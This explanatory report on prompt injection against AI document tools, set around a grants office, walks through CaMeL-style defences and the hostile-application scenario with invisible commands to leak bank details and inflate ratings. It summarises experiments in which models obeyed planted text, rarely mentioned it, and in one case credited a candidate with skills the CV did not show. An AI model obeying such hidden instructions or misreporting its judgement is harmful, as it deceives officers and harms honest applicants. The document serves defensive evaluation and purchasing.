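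Some tools also have to act, for example by sending a letter. The system should then settle its plan before it opens any untrusted text. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant asked to email today's schedule to the user's boss. It commits to two steps, reading the calendar and sending one email to the boss. Hostile text in a calendar entry cannot add a step or change the recipient, but it can alter what the email says.

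### CaMeL and the origin of data

A fixed plan offers less protection when one of its details comes from an untrusted file. In 2023, Willison proposed the division between a planning model and a reading model. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes a flaw that researchers led by Google DeepMind later found in this design. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The planning model never sees the notes, so they can't affect its plan. But the reading model has to find the address in them, and hostile text can make it return the attacker's address instead. The assistant then follows the plan and sends the document to the attacker.

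In 2025, the researchers published a system called CaMeL to address this problem. Its planning model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. A special interpreter runs the program and tags each piece of data with its source and the people who may read it. Anything the program derives from tagged data inherits the tags. Before each action, the interpreter checks these tags against the institution's policies. Bob's address came from the notes, so the interpreter would let the email go only if a policy already allowed that address, and would otherwise ask the user. No model takes part in this check, so instructions in the notes cannot override it.

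Security engineers call this information-flow control, a technique that dates from the 1970s. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) sets out its rules for AI agents. Data derived from both trusted and untrusted sources counts as untrusted. Data derived from two confidential sources is open only to people who may read both. If case officers and the finance team may see bank details, and case officers and auditors may see assessments, then only case officers may see a note that combines the two. An action that sends data out can go ahead only if every recipient is allowed to read the data, or if neither the decision to send it nor any detail that the policy requires to be trusted depends on untrusted text.

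CaMeL's security results are strong, but it completes fewer tasks than an unprotected assistant. Most of the figures come from AgentDojo, a benchmark with a set of planted attacks and 97 ordinary tasks in office work, banking, messaging and travel. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, give its completion rate as 67%. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while the competing system completed 59. The SecureClaw team had adapted CaMeL's published code to its own test software, which may have put CaMeL at a disadvantage.

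Much of the loss arises because the planning model must write its program before it receives any data, so the program has to rely on assumptions about, for instance, how a tool will arrange its output. The loss is smaller for stronger models. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested five models on a benchmark of professional tasks and found that CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest.

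A document pipeline may lose less than the assistants tested in these benchmarks. Those assistants must work out a new plan for each request, whereas the grants tool takes the same few steps with every application. A developer can write those steps by hand once and test them. The loss would return if the office wanted the tool to choose its next step based on what it had read, such as which of last year's files to open.

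### Later improvements

Institutions increasingly buy systems in which several AI agents pass work to each other. CaMeL's protection can fail in these systems even if every agent uses it. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three such agents and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants from a database in which they had planted a hostile command. The first two agents correctly treated the command as untrusted data. The coordinating agent then pasted the summary into its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as its user's instruction and also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

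The remedy resembles a parameterised query. Each agent sends instructions and data to the next one separately, and the interpreter blocks any instruction that contains text from a tool. On a benchmark for groups of agents, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and zero when the separate channels were added. On the professional tasks, the extra protection lowered the completion rate by an average of another 3.2 points. A buyer of a multi-agent product should therefore ask both how each agent is protected and how the agents pass documents to each other.

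Other researchers have tried to reduce how often such systems interrupt people for approval. Kolluri and colleagues at Microsoft built Prudentia, which gives the planning model the security policies in advance so that the model can look for a way to complete the task without needing approval. With one OpenAI model, Prudentia completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without human help, compared with 50.1% for the system it extends and 24.3% for a basic agent that needs approval for every consequential action.

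Prudentia can also ask a person to endorse a whole document, and then treat its text as trusted. If an email contains ten tasks, one endorsement can replace ten approvals. This would be risky in a grants office, because an officer who looked at a PDF and endorsed it would also be vouching for any invisible text. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of the approval screen to future work. For documents from outsiders, that screen would at least have to display the text the model will read, not just the rendered page.

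A further extension covers agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that the basic design used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent, and 6.57 times as many with an added check by two models. Even then, attackers could change what appeared on the screen so that the agent misjudged what it was looking at, although its plan stayed intact. A tool that reads scanned pages as images could have a similar weakness.

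### The three conditions for data theft

An institution can apply a simpler test for the risk of data theft without studying the tool's design. Willison argues that an attacker can steal data through an AI tool when the tool has access to private data, reads untrusted content and has a way to send information out. He calls this combination the "lethal trifecta".

The theft needs all three. Untrusted content lets the attacker reach the model, private data gives the attacker something to steal, and an outbound channel carries it out of the institution. Removing any one completely therefore blocks the theft, even if the model follows every hidden command it reads. Willison notes that when researchers reported such attacks on commercial products, including Microsoft 365 Copilot, the companies usually responded by closing the outbound channel.

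A grants office cannot keep untrusted content away from its tool, because the tool's purpose is to read it. The office can keep private data away from the model by giving it one application at a time, with no archive search. If officers need the archive, the office has to close the outbound channels instead, including drafted replies. These channels are easy to overlook. According to Willison, a tool can leak data by loading an image from an outside website or by offering a link for someone to click, because the web address can contain the stolen information.

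The test covers only theft, not distorted results or unauthorised actions.

### A hostile application in the grants office

Suppose the office adopts a design like this, and an association applies for $40,000 with a PDF that contains invisible text. The text includes a command to send out other applicants' bank details, another to rate the application highly, and a list of awards the association never won.

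Text extraction collects all of this along with the visible pages. The quarantined model then reads the file and may well follow the first command. But it has no access to other applicants' files and no tool for sending anything, so the attempt fails. The file also can't add a step to the plan, which was complete before the file arrived.

The other two passages are more successful. The model enters four in the form's field for the number of previous awards when the true number is zero, and the software accepts it because four is a valid number. If the model must also enter a priority, "high" is valid too. The interpreter can record that both values came from the applicant, but it cannot detect that they are false.

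The summary is harder to protect because it has to be free text. The model might describe the association as an experienced organisation with a strong record and leave out a gap in its budget. Tallam and Miller point out that a summary can also pass a hidden instruction on to its reader, such as a request to forward the file to an outside address. CaMeL checks what goes into tools but not the output it shows to people. The office can display the summary as plain text without working links or images, which prevents them from sending data out but doesn't change the wording.

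The danger lasts beyond this year if the office saves the summary, because next year's tool might retrieve it from the office's own archive and treat it as a colleague's work. The summary therefore has to keep its untrusted label in storage. Tallam and Miller propose a permanent tag for anything that originates in an uploaded file, so that policies can prevent its use in irreversible actions.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept the risk of self-promotion in résumé screening partly because a candidate could get the same benefit by sending an especially impressive résumé. That is reasonable for claims a person can see, but less convincing for invisible text, because an officer can ask for proof of the four awards only if they are visible on the page. The office can make this deception harder, though not impossible, by comparing the awards field with its own records, calculating the priority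 with published rules, and showing the source passage on the original page beside each value. If the page shows no such passage, the officer has a reason to look more closely.

### What the guarantee depends on

The central guarantee of systems like CaMeL, as Peters-Gill and colleagues define it, is that the system takes only steps that appear in a plan based on the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted data can still determine which branch of the plan the system follows. If the plan approves requests under $5,000 automatically and sends larger ones to an officer, an applicant who makes the model record $4,900 can get automatic approval without breaking the guarantee. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering. An office should therefore check, at each branch of its plan, what would happen if the applicant could choose which branch the system follows.

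The guarantee also assumes that the user's request, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy. An officer who copies a paragraph from an application into the request box breaks that assumption, because the planning model then treats the applicant's words as the officer's. Somebody must write the policies and keep them up to date, and a policy that trusts too many addresses will let data out even when the system enforces it correctly. If policies are too strict, officers are constantly asked for approval, and Willison warns that people asked this often start to agree to everything.

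Data can also leak through side channels, which reveal information indirectly. If a program contacts an outside website once for each rejected application, the website's owner can count the rejections without receiving any files. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby et al., 2026) argues that neither CaMeL nor FIDES, the Microsoft system that Prudentia extends, offers a sound guarantee for every program that an agent might write. One difficulty is that a skipped step can reveal information. If a program sends a reminder only when a confidential field is marked "overdue", the absence of a reminder reveals that it is not, even though no labelled data has moved. Such leaks are easier to find in a short plan that a developer has written and checked by hand than in a new program for every request.

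Finally, the guarantee covers only attacks. Kolluri and colleagues exclude errors such as invented facts and misunderstood tasks, which can happen without an attacker. If the system misreads the sports club's $8,000 as $3,000 because the scan is smudged, the plan still runs as intended and every label is correct, but the office records the wrong sum.

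## Experiments with planted instructions

Good system design can keep a hostile application away from other people's files, but the application can still influence its own score and summary. How often it succeeds depends largely on the model, so researchers measure it by experiment. They typically plant text in a copy of a document and compare the model's answers for the copy and the original. In the simplest experiments, they write the planted text in advance and do not revise it when it fails.

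### Grading papers

*This is an Excellent Paper* (Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) reports about 40,000 trials of AI grading at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. The researchers used 72 student papers, from subjects such as biology and English, and 72 much longer research papers. The model awarded zero, one or two points on each of five criteria, such as structure and use of evidence, for a total out of ten. The researchers designed the scoring so that most papers would fall near the middle of the scale, which left room for a planted command to raise the score.

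The researchers used two versions of a command to award full marks. One was a single sentence, and the other was a long paragraph that claimed authority over all earlier instructions. They placed each version at the beginning, middle or end of a paper. Each model graded the clean copy and the six altered copies ten times. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 represented frontier models, the most capable available at the time, and GPT-4o mini represented older and smaller models.

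The commands had a negligible effect on most of the frontier models. Across all three, scores rose by an average of 2.6 percentage points, or about a quarter of a point out of ten. The sample was large enough to rule out chance, but an increase this small would rarely change a grade. Claude Opus 4.5 gave almost the same scores with and without the commands, and the increases for GPT-5.2 were too small to matter.

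Gemini 3 Pro was the exception, as its scores rose by more than 10 percentage points when the long command appeared at the beginning or in the middle of a research paper, although commands at the end had no effect. GPT-4o mini did even worse, with scores rising by nearly 20 percentage points on average, or two points out of ten, and the long command was up to six times as effective as the short one.

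Changes to individual papers can be much larger than averages like these. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) describes a similar test on exam essays, using a simple grading prompt with no protection against injection. The planted command raised scores by an average of 6.43 points on a 27-point scale, but one essay gained only 2 points and another gained 16.

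Responses in the Wharton study almost never mentioned the command, even when the model ignored it. Wanjura and colleagues found a mention in 1.4% of the frontier models' trials and in none of GPT-4o mini's. The rate for the frontier models was 2.3% with the short command and 0.6% with the long one, perhaps partly because the long one included a request for secrecy. A university therefore can't count cheating attempts by reading its tool's comments. A student whose command fails will probably get an ordinary grade and report, and can try a different command next term.

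### Screening résumés

Attacks on résumé screening have had much higher success rates. In *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from 1,000 real LinkedIn profiles and 1,000 job postings, and tested nine models on 150 candidate-job pairs. Each model rated the candidate as no match, a potential match or a strong match. An attack succeeded if the altered résumé received a higher rating than the original.

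The researchers tried four kinds of hidden text, each in four places: a direct command, two forms of data injection (keywords from the job posting and invented work experience), and a false notice that the employer had relaxed the job's requirements. The false notice was usually the most effective. With GPT-4o mini, it succeeded 97.5% of the time, compared with 6.6% for keywords. Mu and colleagues tested twelve configurations, including some models at more than one reasoning setting, and invented experience worked better than direct commands in ten of them.

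Hiring decisions are subjective, so a higher rating is not always wrong. Mu and colleagues therefore asked three people with hiring experience to rate 61 pairings, and identified 19 candidates whom all three considered unsuitable. The models rejected 94.7% of these candidates without an attack, but rated 42.2% of them as potential or strong matches with planted text.

The paper also measures how two defences affect honest applicants. One adds an instruction to reject anyone who tries to cheat, and the other trains the model to recognise instructions that do not belong in a document. Together, they lowered the attack success rate by 26.3 percentage points, but they also lowered the share of unaltered résumés that the model accepted from 46.2% to 26.8%. The added instruction alone lowered that share by 12.5 points and did almost nothing against false job requirements. The training alone lowered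 it by 10.4 points.

If an employer received 1,000 résumés, 50 of which contained planted text, the combined defence would prevent about 13 successful attacks at these rates. It would also reject about 184 honest candidates whom the tool would otherwise have accepted. Some of the 184 may have been poor matches, since the undefended tool is itself unreliable. On 463 unaltered pairings, three of the models gave the same rating only 20.7% of the time. One of them accepted 80.3% of the candidates and another 19.9%. Even so, an employer that measured only attack success would not know that the defence had rejected these honest candidates.

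### Agents that carry out tasks

A grader or résumé screener only produces a judgement, but an agent can also run commands on a computer. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models as agents on 40 tasks, including organising files and repairing software, in isolated test environments. The researchers planted 56 kinds of attack in places such as files, file names and program output. Some were designed to steal passwords, and others to corrupt records or disable security controls.

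Of the experiment's 41,824 attacked runs, 26,220 had no added defence. In those runs, attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average according to an AI judge, while software checks for concrete evidence, such as a stolen file, put the average at 15.4%. The AI judge tended to miss successful attacks when compared with human reviewers, so 19.6% may be somewhat low.

The rates for individual models ranged from 3.2% to 41.9%. The lowest rate, for Claude Sonnet 4.6, is misleading because the model often reached a spending limit and stopped before finishing, which gave it fewer chances to do what the attacker wanted. Nguyen and colleagues warn against reading this rate as robustness.

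GPT-5 completed the user's task in 94.3% of runs that contained an attack, but the attack succeeded in 26.3% of those runs, often because the model treated the planted instruction as a necessary step in the task. An office that checked only whether the work got done would have noticed few problems. No model refused outright in more than 1% of runs.

Defences again had uneven side effects. On a set of especially effective attacks, explicit warnings in the agent's instructions lowered the average success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%. Separate guard models, which check text for harmful content, lowered it only to about 44%. The warnings reduced one model's task completion by 16.9 percentage points but improved it for two others. A buyer would need to see the changes in both attack success and task completion for the model in the product, since neither carries over reliably from one model to another.

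### Why the results differ

GPT-4o mini was tested in all three experiments, with very different results. In the Wharton study, the grades it gave rose by nearly 20 percentage points. Its résumé ratings rose in 6.6% to 97.5% of cases, depending on the planted text. In INFUSE, 33.8% of attacks on it succeeded. Part of the difference comes from the units, because the Wharton study measured an average rise in grades, while the other two measured how often attacks succeeded. The rest comes from the task, the attack and how each team set up the model.

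Newer models are often harder to manipulate, but a buyer cannot rely on a model's age or size to judge its resistance. In the résumé benchmark, attacks succeeded about 91% of the time against GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and about 39% against the older GPT-4o mini. In INFUSE, GPT-5 also did worse than the much smaller GPT-5-Nano, at 26.3% compared with 8.4%.

A model's reasoning setting can affect its resistance to planted instructions more than the choice of model does. A reasoning model works through intermediate steps before it answers, which takes time and money. Mu and colleagues found that attacks on GPT-5 Mini succeeded about 95% of the time at its minimal setting and about 20% at its high one. A provider that turns reasoning down to save money could therefore remove most of a tool's protection without changing the model.

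When an attack does succeed, a model's reasoning may make the result more convincing. In *Trojan Horses in Recruiting*, Wirth (2026) gave two versions of one model three invented CVs for a data science job. The CV of the weakest candidate, a supermarket cashier, contained a hidden command to select that candidate. The standard version complied and credited the candidate with technical skills that the CV did not mention, a claim a recruiter could easily check. The reasoning version's justification was instead that a native German speaker would fit in best at an office in Mannheim. With a more complicated command, though, some of the attacker's wording appeared in the reasoning version's recommendation. This small case study cannot show how often either result occurs.

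The position of the planted text also matters, but its effect varies. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), which tested AI reviewers of research papers, found that text at the end worked much better on Gemini 3 Flash than text anywhere else. In the Wharton study, text at the end had no effect on Gemini 3 Pro, a model from the same family. An institution that tests only one position may therefore miss the one where its tool is vulnerable. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, wording made more difference than position, and repeating the text did not reliably help. Planted text could soften the written criticism as well as raise the score, so a test that compares only scores will miss some of the harm.

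Planted text can only work if it reaches the model. An uploaded application always reaches the grants tool, but a file in the archive does so only if the tool's search selects it. Many experiments skip this step and give the planted text directly to the model. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, found that searches using natural questions never returned ordinary planted text in 11 document collections. Text optimised for the search came up almost every time, and optimising it cost as little as 21 cents per question. In one test, a single email optimised this way led a group of agents to leak secret access keys in more than 80% of trials. The search step therefore offers very little protection against skilled attackers, though it offers some against careless ones.

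The success rate also depends on whether the model has to act. Planted text can influence a grader just by shifting a judgement the model is already making, but it usually has to cause a separate action to misuse an agent. A long task, however, gives the text many places to appear. In INFUSE, models that took more steps in unattacked runs tended to have higher attack success rates. This pattern did not appear within any one model's runs, so the extra steps may not be the cause.

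### Attackers who revise their text

The experiments so far used text that the researchers had prepared in advance, but a determined attacker can keep changing the text until an attack works. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against such adaptive attacks. Some were meant to stop prompt injection, and others to stop users from extracting forbidden content. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used software that tried an attack, measured its effect and revised it. They also ran an online contest with more than 500 participants.

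Most of the defences had reported attack success rates close to zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two defences that rearrange or mark the text in the prompt let through as few as 1% of attacks from a standard list, but more than 95% of adaptive ones. For a model specially trained to resist injection, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. Attackers evaded three of the four detectors (programs that scan for hostile input) more than 90% of the time, and the fourth 71% of the time. Human attackers collectively succeeded in every case the researchers evaluated.

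A low attack success rate on a fixed list of attacks may show only that the defence recognises those attacks, since its developers may have used similar ones to build it. Nasr and colleagues observe that defences that stop almost every attack in public tests are often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

These attackers had advantages that most applicants lack. They had ample computing power, and in some tests they could see a detector's suspicion rating for each attempt. An applicant who bought the same product to practise on would be much closer to their position than one who submits a single form and waits for a reply.

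*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week public contest sponsored by the UK government's AI Security Institute and several AI companies. Staff of the institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, contributed to the paper. The 464 participants competed for a share of $40,000 and made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most of the 41 scenarios, they had to make an agent take a harmful action and leave no sign of it in its final answer.

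The contestants succeeded 8,648 times, and no model withstood every attack. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even against Claude Opus 4.5, contestants found at least one working attack in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results. Successes continued at a fairly steady rate against every model, with no sign that the contestants were running out of ideas.

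The contest also showed that a model's measured robustness depends on the test attacks. Dziemian and colleagues collected successful attacks and tried them on the other models. Attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A provider could therefore report an attack success rate of zero for a strong model by testing it only with attacks collected from weak ones.

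The contest figures are not estimates of how often real attacks succeed. Contestants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. An outsider would normally have neither advantage, so the researchers treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks of this type. However, the rates include every clumsy early attempt, so an attacker who starts with a text that has already worked on a strong model can expect to do better.

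### Figures from the laboratories

AI companies publish some of their results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. In February 2026 VentureBeat reported Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which vary widely with the setting. VentureBeat's later report on Claude Opus 4.8, based on a system card from May, shows that results can depend heavily on safeguards outside the model. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) in September.

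| Model | Setting | Attempts | Added safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding | 200 | No | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen | 1 | No | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen | 200 | No | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen | 200 | Yes | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Web browser | 1 | No | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Web browser | 1 | Yes | 0.5% |
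| GPT-6 Astra | Coding, tools and screen use | 15 | Yes | 8.5% |

The companies used different attacks and tasks, so the rows do not form a ranking. A buyer should ask what a single percentage refers to. For example, a salesperson could truthfully quote a 0% attack success rate for Claude Opus 4.6, although a persistent attacker usually succeeded when the same model operated a screen. The 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 depends on Anthropic's safeguards, so an institution that gets the model through another company's product needs to check whether they are switched on.

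GPT-6 Astra's results differed between OpenAI's own tests and attacks from elsewhere. In OpenAI's automated tests, the model resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, up from 96.23%. It was also tested on 1,810 attacks from contests run by Gray Swan, the company that ran the contest Dziemian and colleagues describe. At least one attack succeeded within 15 attempts in an estimated 8.5% of cases, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

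The number of attempts explains some of the gap, since 15 independent tries at 0.21% each would produce a success about 3% of the time. Differences between the attacks probably explain much of the rest. OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker and evaluates them with tests from the same programme, so its tests are more likely to resemble attacks the model was trained on. Gray Swan's set is also a fixed list of attacks from contests held months before the model's release. Neither figure measures how Astra would fare against someone who revised each attack after seeing it fail.

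Fixed tests also become less useful over time. VentureBeat noted that OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 covered a single route of attack and used attacks the company already knew about. By September, OpenAI had dropped two of its older injection tests because recent models had almost perfect scores on them. A provider that still quotes such a test is giving an accurate score that no longer distinguishes between current models.

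Progress on one test may not appear on another. According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on Gray Swan's benchmark, but fell between two earlier models on coding and computer-use safety tests. The company later described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to date on the external benchmark. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 had a low failure rate when attacks came directly through chat, and higher rates when they came through tools and outside content. A grants office should look at the figures for outside content, because attacks on its tools will arrive in applicants' files.

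### Repeated attempts and clean results

Small success rates add up over many attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. The chance that *k* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If the success rate is 0.5%, as it was for the strongest model in Gray Swan's contest, the chance that 200 attempts all fail is 0.995^200, or about 37%. That leaves a 63% chance of at least one success. The same formula gives the 95% figure for the consultant who files 300 applications a year with a 1% chance of success each time.

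Each attempt can come from a different applicant. If 2% of the grants office's 10,000 monthly applications contain planted text, the office receives 200 attempts a month. At a success rate of 0.5%, it should expect about one successful attack a month, with a 63% chance of at least one in any given month.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't help predict the next. Real attempts are often not independent. At 17.8% per attempt, 200 independent attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 would almost certainly have included a success, but the measured rate was 78.6%. This is probably because attacks succeeded easily in some scenarios and nearly always failed in others. The formula overstates the chance of at least one success when scenarios differ in this way. An attacker who learns from each failure can raise the chance again, so the result is only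 a rough guide.

A second calculation applies when no attack succeeds. Suppose the office tests 100 applications with planted commands and none of the commands works. The true success rate could still be above zero. If it were 3%, the chance of 100 failures in a row would be 0.97^100, or about 5%, and a higher rate would make that chance smaller. Statisticians therefore call 3% the 95% upper bound on the success rate.

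For a different number of tests, *n*, the bound is the value of *p* that solves (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. For all but very small tests the answer is close to:

3/*n*

To show that attacks succeed less than 1% of the time, an office would need about 300 tests without a successful attack. Showing a rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000. The 200 failed attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 in restricted coding give an upper bound of 1.5%. At that rate, the next 200 attacks would include at least one success about 95% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 had no successful attacks across 129 browser environments with its safeguards on and extended reasoning off. If those environments were a fair sample, up to about 2.3% of similar ones could still be vulnerable.

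The bound also requires independent tests. If the office pastes one command into 300 applications, it learns mostly about how the tool handles that command. Even 300 different commands support a conclusion only about attacks of the same general kind. The defence that let through 2% of listed attacks let through 96% of adaptive ones, so it would have failed badly in use even if its developers had tested many more listed attacks.

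### From a tested model to a finished product

A single successful attack proves that a particular model can be manipulated in a particular setup. Trying the same attack on many models can also show which ones resist it better. Predicting how a product will behave from these results is much harder, because a document tool adds its own instructions, software and safeguards.

Nguyen and colleagues measured part of this difference. They repeated 456 attacks that had succeeded in their test software in two commercial coding products, Claude Code and Codex CLI, using the same models and tasks. Only 102 of them, or 22.4%, worked again. Some of the drop may be due to chance, since Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks often failed on a second try even against the same model. Nguyen and colleagues also repeated only successful attacks, so they could not find any that had failed in the test software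 but would work in the products.

Many experiments also skip the first steps of the document pipeline. Wanjura and colleagues gave the models plain text, and Mu and colleagues hid some of their text with web-page formatting codes. In an office, the text would arrive inside a PDF or a scan, and extraction software might drop the hidden passage or move it, which could change its effect. Mu and colleagues caution that their results may differ for other document formats.

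Later steps can also change the outcome. A system such as CaMeL can block an unauthorised email even when the model has followed a planted command to send it, so the attack success rate for the model alone would overstate that risk. Measuring the harm from a false summary would require an experiment in which some officers see the original page and others see only the summary.

The amount of harm also depends on how many hostile files arrive. If 10% of attacks succeed, an office that receives five hostile applications a month can expect one successful attack every two months, while an office that receives 500 can expect 50 a month. Experiments cannot measure how many hostile files an office receives, because the researchers decide how many to plant.

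## Experiments with unusual but innocent inputs

A tester would normally compare a tool's results with the correct answers to measure how well it handles awkward files from honest applicants. The sum requested has a correct answer, but a priority rating often does not, since two experienced officers may disagree about it.

### Testing without an answer key

Software engineers call this difficulty the oracle problem. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) traces one way around it to T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu, who proposed it in 1998 and named it metamorphic testing. A metamorphic test changes an input in a way that should not matter and checks that the result stays the same. The tester does not need to know whether the sports club deserves a high or a medium priority, only that the priority should stay the same when the club's letter arrives as a scan.

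The rule that links the two results is called a metamorphic relation. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example that replacing a word with a synonym should not change whether a program classifies a review as positive. Once a tester has written the rule, software can apply it to any number of documents. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) ran about 560,000 tests on three models with only 36 relations.

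A tool can pass every test of this kind and still be wrong, for example by rating every application "medium". The change must also be harmless, which is not always obvious. *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data* (Zhang, Ye and Zha, 2026) reordered the rows of tables but left out claims about positions such as "first", because the new order could make a true claim false.

### The same record in four file formats

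Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Not as Sweet by Another Name*, ran metamorphic tests on the file-upload services of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba. The four tasks were medical exam questions, decisions about records with health and demographic details, decisions designed to reveal discrimination, and predictions of credit card default. For each task, they saved each of 250 cases as plain text, Markdown (text with simple symbols for headings and lists), JSON (labelled fields) and CSV (a table with commas between the values). Each service processed every file three times, for a total of 48,000 runs.

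The format can matter because each service converts the file before the model receives it. Plain text keeps its order as a narrative, while a CSV file arrives as headers and separate values. The researchers checked three things that should not depend on this. Let *x* be the content of a case, and *f* and *g* two formats. The first test requires the same decision, *D*, in both:

*D*(*x*, *f*) = *D*(*x*, *g*)

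The second compares the evidence, *E*, that the service cites for its decision. The researchers sorted the evidence into categories such as age or symptom, and divided the number of categories that both answers cite by the number that either cites. This overlap must be at least 0.3:

overlap(*E*(*x*, *f*), *E*(*x*, *g*)) ≥ 0.3

If one answer cites age and symptom, and the other cites symptom, gender and occupation, they share one of four categories. The overlap is 0.25, so the case fails.

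The third test concerns stability, *S*, which is 1 if all three runs give the same decision and 0 if they do not:

*S*(*x*, *f*) = *S*(*x*, *g*)

A case that is erratic in both formats passes this third test, so a low failure rate does not prove that a service is stable.

| Task | Decision changed | Evidence drifted | Stability changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 50.42% | 16.43% | 51.94% |
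| Health and demographic records | 38.17% | 20.03% | 54.80% |
| Decisions that may reveal discrimination | 14.97% | 35.52% | 17.10% |
| Credit card default | 61.77% | 28.60% | 57.50% |
| Average | 41.33% | 25.14% | 45.33% |

A case counts as changed if any two of the four formats led to different decisions, so the rate for any particular pair of formats is usually lower. On the first two tasks, switching from plain text to Markdown changed fewer than 10% of decisions in seven of the eight combinations of service and task, while switching to CSV changed between 14% and 74%.

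CSV also reduced accuracy the most. On the health and demographic records, average accuracy across the four services fell from 93.05% with plain text to 67.92% with CSV. The effect depended heavily on the service. With CSV, Alibaba's service lost 56 percentage points on these records but gained 1.6 points on the exam questions.

In one credit case, Google's service predicted that a 50-year-old married man would default when given his record in Markdown, and cited his late payment and balance. Given the same record as JSON, it predicted that he would not default, and its evidence included his age, gender and marital status. In 36.44% of the cases where the evidence changed, the decision stayed the same. An officer who compared only the decisions would miss these cases, but a rejected applicant who asked for the reasons would get different ones depending on the file format.

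### Reversals that an average hides

On the medical questions, 16.14% of the decisions by Anthropic's service differed between Markdown and JSON, although its scores were close, at 55.43% with Markdown and 57.16% with JSON. In a set of 250 questions, that is about 40 changed answers but a difference of only about four correct ones. The scores were close because the questions the service got right only in Markdown nearly offset those it got right only in JSON. A buyer who saw only the scores could reasonably conclude that the choice of format hardly matters. In a grants office, however, it would matter to the applicants, because wrongly approving one club does not compensate another that was wrongly rejected.

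Zhang, Cheng and colleagues tried two remedies on the first two tasks. Taking a majority vote over three runs lowered the share of changed decisions by only 7.08 percentage points, since a format that misleads the model tends to mislead it every time. The other remedy, format routing, converts every file to the format that worked best for that service and task in earlier tests. It lowered the share by 44.21 points, from an average of about 44.3% to almost zero.

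That result is weak evidence, because once every file is in the same format, the original format can hardly cause a difference, whether or not the decisions are right. The gain in accuracy is better evidence. On the health and demographic records, the accuracy of OpenAI's service rose from 69.93% with CSV to 98.67% after conversion to Markdown. Routing also requires a conversion that loses no information, which is possible for a CSV file but often not for a smudged scan.

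### How far the format study applies today

The study used models that are now old, including GPT-4o from August 2024 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. It covered no PDFs or scans, and the researchers excluded Excel files because Google's service returned parsing errors. They built the dataset of health and demographic records themselves, and two experts checked only 20 groups of converted files to see whether the files in each group had the same meaning. The largest drop in accuracy is 53.63% in the abstract but 56.00% in the body, and the detailed results for Alibaba match the 56.00% figure.

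Randomness also accounts for part of the 41.33%. More than 95% of the health and demographic records got the same decision in all three runs when OpenAI's service received them as plain text, but only 14% did when it received them as CSV. Sending the same CSV file twice would therefore have produced some of the differences found between formats, and the researchers did not subtract these.

Zhang, Ye and Zha did measure how often decisions change when an identical request is repeated, and they used newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. They rewrote tables as lists, sentences or JSON and changed the order of rows and columns. Each of the seven models classified 32% to 43% of the rows differently in at least one of the rewritten versions. Repeating an identical request changed only 2% to 9% of decisions for the downloadable models. The average score changed by less than a point for some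 models and by up to seven points for others. These tests did not involve file uploads, so they do not replicate the format study, but they show that newer models' decisions still depend on how a table is written.

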